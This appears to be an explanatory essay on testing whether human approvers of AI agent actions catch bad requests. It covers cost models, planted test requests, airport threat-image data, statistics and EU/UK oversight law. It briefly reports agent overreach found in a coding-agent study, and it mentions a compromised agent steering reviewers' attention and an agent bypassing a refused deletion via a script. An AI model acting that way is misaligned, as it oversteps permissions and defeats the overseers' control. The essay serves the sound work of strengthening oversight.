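| | Payment, two-minute comparison | Shell command, ten-second look | Shell command, automated check | Pricing rule, two-hour review |
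|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are bad (p) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Catch rate (c) | 90% | 13.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Loss from a bad one (L) | $8,000 | $500 | $500 | $20,000 |
| **Loss avoided per request** | $72 | $0.07 | $0.42 | $400 |
| Cost of review (k) | $2 | $0.17 | $0.02 | $120 |
| False-refusal rate (f) | 2% | 3% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Cost of refusing a good one (B) | $200 | $5 | $5 | $5,000 |
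| **Cost of wrong refusals per request** | $3.96 | $0.15 | $0.02 | $400 |
| **Net gain per request** | +$66 | −$0.25 | +$0.38 | −$120 |

The payment check is worth keeping even if these guesses are badly wrong. The ten-second look at a command would be worthwhile only if a bad command cost more than about $2,300 on average. If the person looked only at commands the software had already passed, that figure would rise to about $37,000, because people caught so few of the bad commands the software missed. A live database could easily be worth that much, but it would be better for someone who knows the database to spend several minutes on the request.

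The pricing review loses money despite the large stakes because the approver is mostly guessing. A trial on 5 percent of customers would cut the loss from a bad rule to about $1,000. If the trial caught every bad rule, it would save an average of $3,800 per proposal (20 percent of $19,000). Even if the delay cost $1,000 for each good rule, the company would still gain an average of $3,000 per proposal.

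The result depends heavily on how much weight the company gives a missed danger. Turan set the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and for a missed catastrophe at 50, and found that sending almost everything to a person gave the lowest total penalty. That calculation assumed the person never tires, so in practice k should include some of the approver's attention as well as her time.

Mistakes can also spread when an agent builds on earlier work that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, h the expected harm from one such action by itself, and β the strength of the spread. The average cost per action is then

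(1 − a) × k + a × h × (1 + βa),

which is lowest when a = (k − h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1. In one example, the harm is only a third of the cost of a review, so no single action seems worth checking. The cheapest policy is still to review about a fifth of them. The model assumes that a reviewed action does no harm, which makes review look better than it is.

Lowering p may be cheaper than adding reviews. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing the statement of what the user had permitted raised Claude Code's overreach from 0.0 to 17.1 percent of test scenarios. The researchers designed those scenarios to reveal overreach, so rates in ordinary use should be lower. But suppose a task needs 50 shell commands, and a sentence about which files the agent may touch cuts the share of bad commands from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. Writing the sentence takes a minute, which costs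 $1, and avoids an average of $12.50 in losses.

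## Test whether the approval step works

The company has now chosen a form of approval for each of its six actions, but several of those choices depend on guesses about how many bad requests a person will catch. The company can't check those guesses against its approval log, because careful and careless approvers can have almost the same approval rate.

Suppose 1 percent of requests are bad and an approver wrongly refuses 2 percent of the good ones. She approves 97.0 percent of all requests if she catches every bad one and 98.0 percent if she catches none. The rate could change by as much if she were slightly busier or more cautious one month.

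Asking the approver how sure she is won't show whether she catches bad requests, since the programmers who missed silent defects were mostly confident in the code. To measure her catch rate, someone has to know which requests were bad.

### What a 98 percent approval rate proves

American police often need a judge's warrant to search a home. An officer submits a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications that officers in Utah filed electronically over almost three years. Judges approved 93 percent at the first attempt and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges decided one application in ten within a minute.

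Careful judges could still have approved 98 percent of applications if few of them were bad. The catch rate can't be higher than the refusal rate divided by the share of bad applications. By refusing 2 percent, the judges could have caught every bad application if 2 percent were bad, but at most a tenth of them if 20 percent were. Nobody knows the true share, and it depends partly on how selective the police were. Tech Policy Press' *Electronic warrants undermine our rights* argues that the trouble of applying in person used to discourage officers from seeking weak warrants, so electronic filing may have raised the share of bad applications.

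The final approval rate also omits some useful refusals. If a judge sends an application back and the officer narrows the search, the log ends with an approval even though the review worked.

Other findings are stronger evidence against the judges. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared review times with document lengths and estimate that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the warrants they approved. The estimate held up when they allowed for repeated text and simpler kinds of case. Within some districts, one judge was 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than another. If those judges received similar applications, they can't all have been applying the same standard, though the gap doesn't show who was right.

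The researchers also read a random sample of approved applications and found some that were unconstitutionally vague or contained errors the judge should have caught. The sample doesn't give a catch rate, because that also requires knowing how many bad applications the judges refused.

A warrant has legal force even if the judge reviewed it badly. Courts can admit evidence obtained under an invalid warrant if the police relied on the warrant in good faith, so later proceedings rarely correct the judge's mistake.

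### Plant requests you know are bad

A company can test its approvers more directly by sending them requests it knows are bad. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing invented failures and replays of near misses with the ordinary requests and counting how many the overseers catch. For the office agent, the test could run as follows.

1. Choose the bad actions that would cost the company most, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the contract.
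2. Make sure that a careful approver could find the fault where she would normally look, and have the software discard the action whatever she answers.
3. Add harmless requests that look similar, such as a payment to a supplier that really has changed banks and has a signed amendment on file.
4. Mix these into ordinary work at random times, and keep the bad ones about as rare as real bad requests.
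5. Record each answer with the type of task, the time taken and how many requests came before it that day.
6. Give the same requests to the automated check on its own.

The harmless lookalikes show whether she recognises fraud or refuses every new account number. Someone can also recheck the ordinary requests she refused to get a fuller false-refusal rate. The company should keep the tests out of any data used to train the agent.

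Replays of old requests need more preparation, because the right answers may be unknown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having people judge them first with plenty of time and resources. The company can then see how many of the same faults approvers catch under their usual workload.

A reviewer's attention can fade quickly, so it matters how far into a session they are. The Swiss airport-security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of baggage screeners whose detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. An average for the whole day would not show this drop.

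Here are some invented results from 100 planted bad requests.

| | Payments | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests planted | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by the approver | 43 | 8 |
| Caught by the automated check | 15 | 42 |
| Caught by at least one of them | 46 | 43 |
| Caught by the approver alone | 31 | 1 |

The approver is very useful for payments and adds almost nothing for commands, but her overall catch rate of 51 percent doesn't show this difference. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a single measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the people miss. Here it would be 11 percent. This summarizes the remaining risk well, but the company needs the separate rows to decide where to spend people's time.

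The test should also check what would happen without an approver. If the bank would have blocked 20 of the 31 payments that only the approver caught, she prevented 11 losses.

Finally, someone has to test whether refusing an action stops it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking that a rejection blocks every route to the action and that a changed action needs a new approval. If the agent can still run a refused deletion through a script, it doesn't matter how often the approver catches bad actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also recommends measuring how well people intervene and whether the system recovers afterwards.

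### How many tests to run

Suppose an approver catches 5 of 20 planted requests. Her measured catch rate is 25 percent, but with so few tests, luck has a large effect. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For x catches in n tests, the 95 percent interval is

[x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84).

| Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
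|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 25 of 100 | 25% | 18% to 34% |
| 100 of 400 | 25% | 21% to 29% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

With 5 catches in 20 and a false-refusal rate of 3 percent, her approval could lower the odds that an action is bad by as much as 45 percent or as little as 8 percent, which would make the step almost worthless. Even if she caught all 20, she could still miss about one bad request in six.

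Collecting enough tests can take months. If an approver handles 40 requests a day and one in a hundred is a bad request planted as a test, she gets two tests a week. Twenty tests take ten weeks, and a hundred take nearly a year. Five approvers who do the same work could complete a hundred in ten weeks, but the results would measure the approval step as a whole and reveal little about any one approver. The uncertainty would also be somewhat larger than the formula gives, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

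Dividing a hundred test results among four types of task and two halves of the day leaves about 12 in each group, so it is better to start with the one or two kinds of action that could do the most damage.

A short session in which half the requests are bad gives quicker results, but it only shows what approvers can catch when they expect trouble. If they fail even then, the request probably doesn't contain the deciding fact in a form they can use. If they do well in the short session but badly in ordinary work, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, the likelier causes are rarity, fatigue or lack of time, which clearer requests alone won't fix.

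### What airports have learned from planted images

Planted tests are older than airport security. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 work by Broadbent, who noted that people had often suggested it for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

Airports call their version threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether the object was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Airports typically add these pictures to 1 to 4 percent of bag images.

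*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of whether the scores mean anything. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images weren't too easy, which is good enough for a first impression or for comparing groups.

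If r is the reliability of one set of tests, k times as many tests should have a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

So 200 images would give a reliability of about 0.82, and 20 would give only 0.32. If approvers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, roughly two thirds of the variation in their scores after 20 tests would be due to luck.

When a score affects someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener in each half-year, and reaching 0.9 took 481. In the last half-year, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen. Yet European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores.

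The researchers also compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores found more of these items, and the odds of finding one were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in score. But screeners caught 79 percent of the real items, a lower share than of the planted images. Planted tests can therefore show which screeners are better or whether a team is improving, but the scores may overstate how many real items they catch.

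One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners became more skilled or because they began to recognise the images. An approver could similarly learn that every test involves a supplier she has never heard of.

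The airport data contain no false-alarm rate, so a screener who stopped nearly every bag would score very well. The system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained nothing worse than a large bottle of liquid.

It is less clear whether planted images make screeners better. Airports hope that more frequent threats and immediate feedback will keep people alert, and inserted targets have reduced misses in the laboratory. But the airport study had no comparison group without planted images, so it can't show how much the images helped.

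The feedback can also backfire. A screener who reports a suspicious object and learns that it wasn't planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Approval software should therefore not announce "this was not a test" when someone refuses a real payment, because the person might take the message as a reason to approve the payment.

### How often to test, and what to tell people

Planting many bad requests gives faster results but changes what the company is measuring. Suppose 0.1 percent of requests are real bad ones, and the company plants enough to make up another 3 percent. About 30 of every 31 bad requests the approver sees are tests, and she will probably become more alert. This is fine if the tests continue permanently, because the extra alertness is then part of her normal work. If the company tests for a month and then stops, the result will overstate how well she does afterwards.

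Tests also use up the reviewer's attention. In Turan's model of a reviewer who gets tired, with a capacity of 25 requests, adding five tests to a day of 25 real requests would do little harm, but adding 25 could cause the reviewer to miss real problems.

A third danger is that she starts to treat every strange request as a test. If she refuses a fraudulent invoice but assumes the company sent it as a test, nobody will warn the supplier or look for the fraudster. Someone should follow up each refused request that was not a test.

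Testing people without their knowledge also raises an ethical problem, since it involves deceiving them at work and recording their mistakes. The airport's approach is a reasonable compromise. Its screeners knew that planted images measured their performance, but not which bags would contain one. The company can likewise explain in advance that it will run tests, what they are for and who sees the results, without giving the dates.

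Completely secret tests might show more natural behavior until someone finds out about them, but then the staff may trust neither the requests nor the managers. The software should tell an approver soon after she misses a test, because otherwise she may believe she has really deleted the company's customer records. Small samples are unreliable, so no one should lose a bonus over the results of 20 tests.

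### Cheaper signs that an approval is empty

Planted tests take work, so companies often look at behaviour they already record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists measures such as the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each request and the share of requests that people override.

Response time is most useful when it is too short for the approver to have read the whole request. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word request takes two and a half minutes to read, so someone who approves it in 20 seconds hasn't read it all. A long response time doesn't show that the approver read the request, because the window may have been open for ten minutes while they were at lunch. People can also give useful answers to short requests quickly, as in Yan's trial, where they spent about eight seconds on each action and still blocked most of the overreach.

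Asking approvers for a reason produces better evidence if the question is specific. An approver could write "Looks fine" about any request, but a colleague can check "The account on the invoice ends in 9026 and so does the one in the contract." However, an approver in a hurry can copy a reason from the agent's own explanation, and if a form requires a reason for every harmless command, approvers will soon resort to stock phrases.

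Agreement between two approvers can be badly misleading, because two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree, even if they refuse requests at random. If each refuses 2 percent of requests at random, they will agree about 96 percent of the time. Two careful approvers who each catch 90 percent of bad requests and wrongly refuse 5 percent of good ones will agree only about 90 percent of the time, assuming that 1 percent of requests are bad and the approvers' mistakes are independent.

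If two approvers disagree about a request that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and the company can examine the case to find out what one saw and the other missed. Agreement is less useful, because two people can both approve a bad payment if neither can see who owns the account, or if the second approves because the first already has.

A newer idea is to make the approver predict what the agent will do before she allows it. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes software that has her type this prediction in plain language, then compares it with what the agent really does, not with the agent's description of it. The planned tests include changed settings, hidden side effects and misleading summaries, and they count wrongly flagged requests as well as problems caught.

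The design compares this with ordinary confirmation and with questions that the agent writes. The last condition is useful because a compromised agent could write questions that direct attention away from the harm. A companion poster by Sabri describes a pilot in high school computer science classes. Both abstracts describe methods but give no results, so it is too early to say whether prediction helps.

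Asking approvers to predict what a command will do should at least expose those who don't understand it. An office manager who predicts that it will "clean up some files" doesn't know that it will erase the only copy of the audit records. But a correct prediction isn't enough to make an approval informative, because she could accurately predict that the agent will pay $8,000 to the account ending in 9026 without knowing that the account belongs to a fraudster.

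### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that pays invoices probably would not. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

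The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't prescribe a test. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is important because a second person who simply trusts the first adds little.

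These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

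Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing someone a loan. A company can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". European guidance says the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises advice that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

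The United Kingdom has since gone its own way. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that more permissive rules replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. They still depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, sets out what this means. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) asks for a person who

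- reviews the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- is able to influence the outcome;
- has the discretion and authority to change it;
- has enough training to understand the system and its limits;
- takes the relevant information into account.

The reviewer should check every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave the other decisions with no human involvement. Planted tests don't conflict with this, since they test the reviewer and don't replace the review.

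When the regulator looked at automated recruitment, it found that most employers believed humans were meaningfully involved, but in practice their tools were making decisions alone. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case in which software rated applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager looked carefully at the green applicants but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager's decisions could therefore be informative for the green applicants but not for the red ones, which is a good reason to measure the two groups separately.

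The British criteria mostly describe the conditions for a good review rather than its results. A reviewer could have the authority, the training and the documents, think about every case, and still miss most of the bad decisions.

### When people can't do what the rule requires

In 2022, Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. He concluded, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts, that people generally could not perform the oversight functions the policies gave them. In his view, such policies can do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty system seem acceptable. He proposed that agencies produce evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the system.

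The reply that an imperfect reviewer is better than none answers Green only if the system would have been in use anyway. The reply has some support, since false accusations in Michigan's benefit system were much less common where a person took part. But suppose a company without an approval step would let its agent take 1,000 risky actions a year, of which 1 percent, or 10, are bad. Reassured by an approver who catches 60 percent of bad actions, the company lets the agent attempt 3,000 risky actions instead. Now 30 are bad, and the approver stops 18 of them. The other 12 get through, so the company suffers more harm than it would have without the approver.

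Another reply is that Green's conclusion is about policies in general, and some reviews are much easier than others, such as a bookkeeper comparing two account numbers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 framework with four conditions for effective oversight, one of which is that the person intends to do the job and is prepared for it. But the framework has no validated test, so meeting its conditions on paper doesn't establish that a particular approval step works.

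The most convincing reply would be to accept Green's demand for evidence. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, does this by treating human review as a control that needs validation like any other, including direct evaluation of its timing, its effectiveness and the ways it can fail. A company that did the same could keep the payment approval because tests support it, and stop relying on a person to spot dangerous commands if tests don't support that.

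The test results also matter for deciding whom to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" out of concern that people hold the nearest human operator responsible even when that person had little control over what the machine did. An approver is easy to blame because her name is in the log. If the company's own tests show that its approvers catch only one dangerous command in four, it should expect them to miss more, and punishing whoever approves the next one would be unfair.
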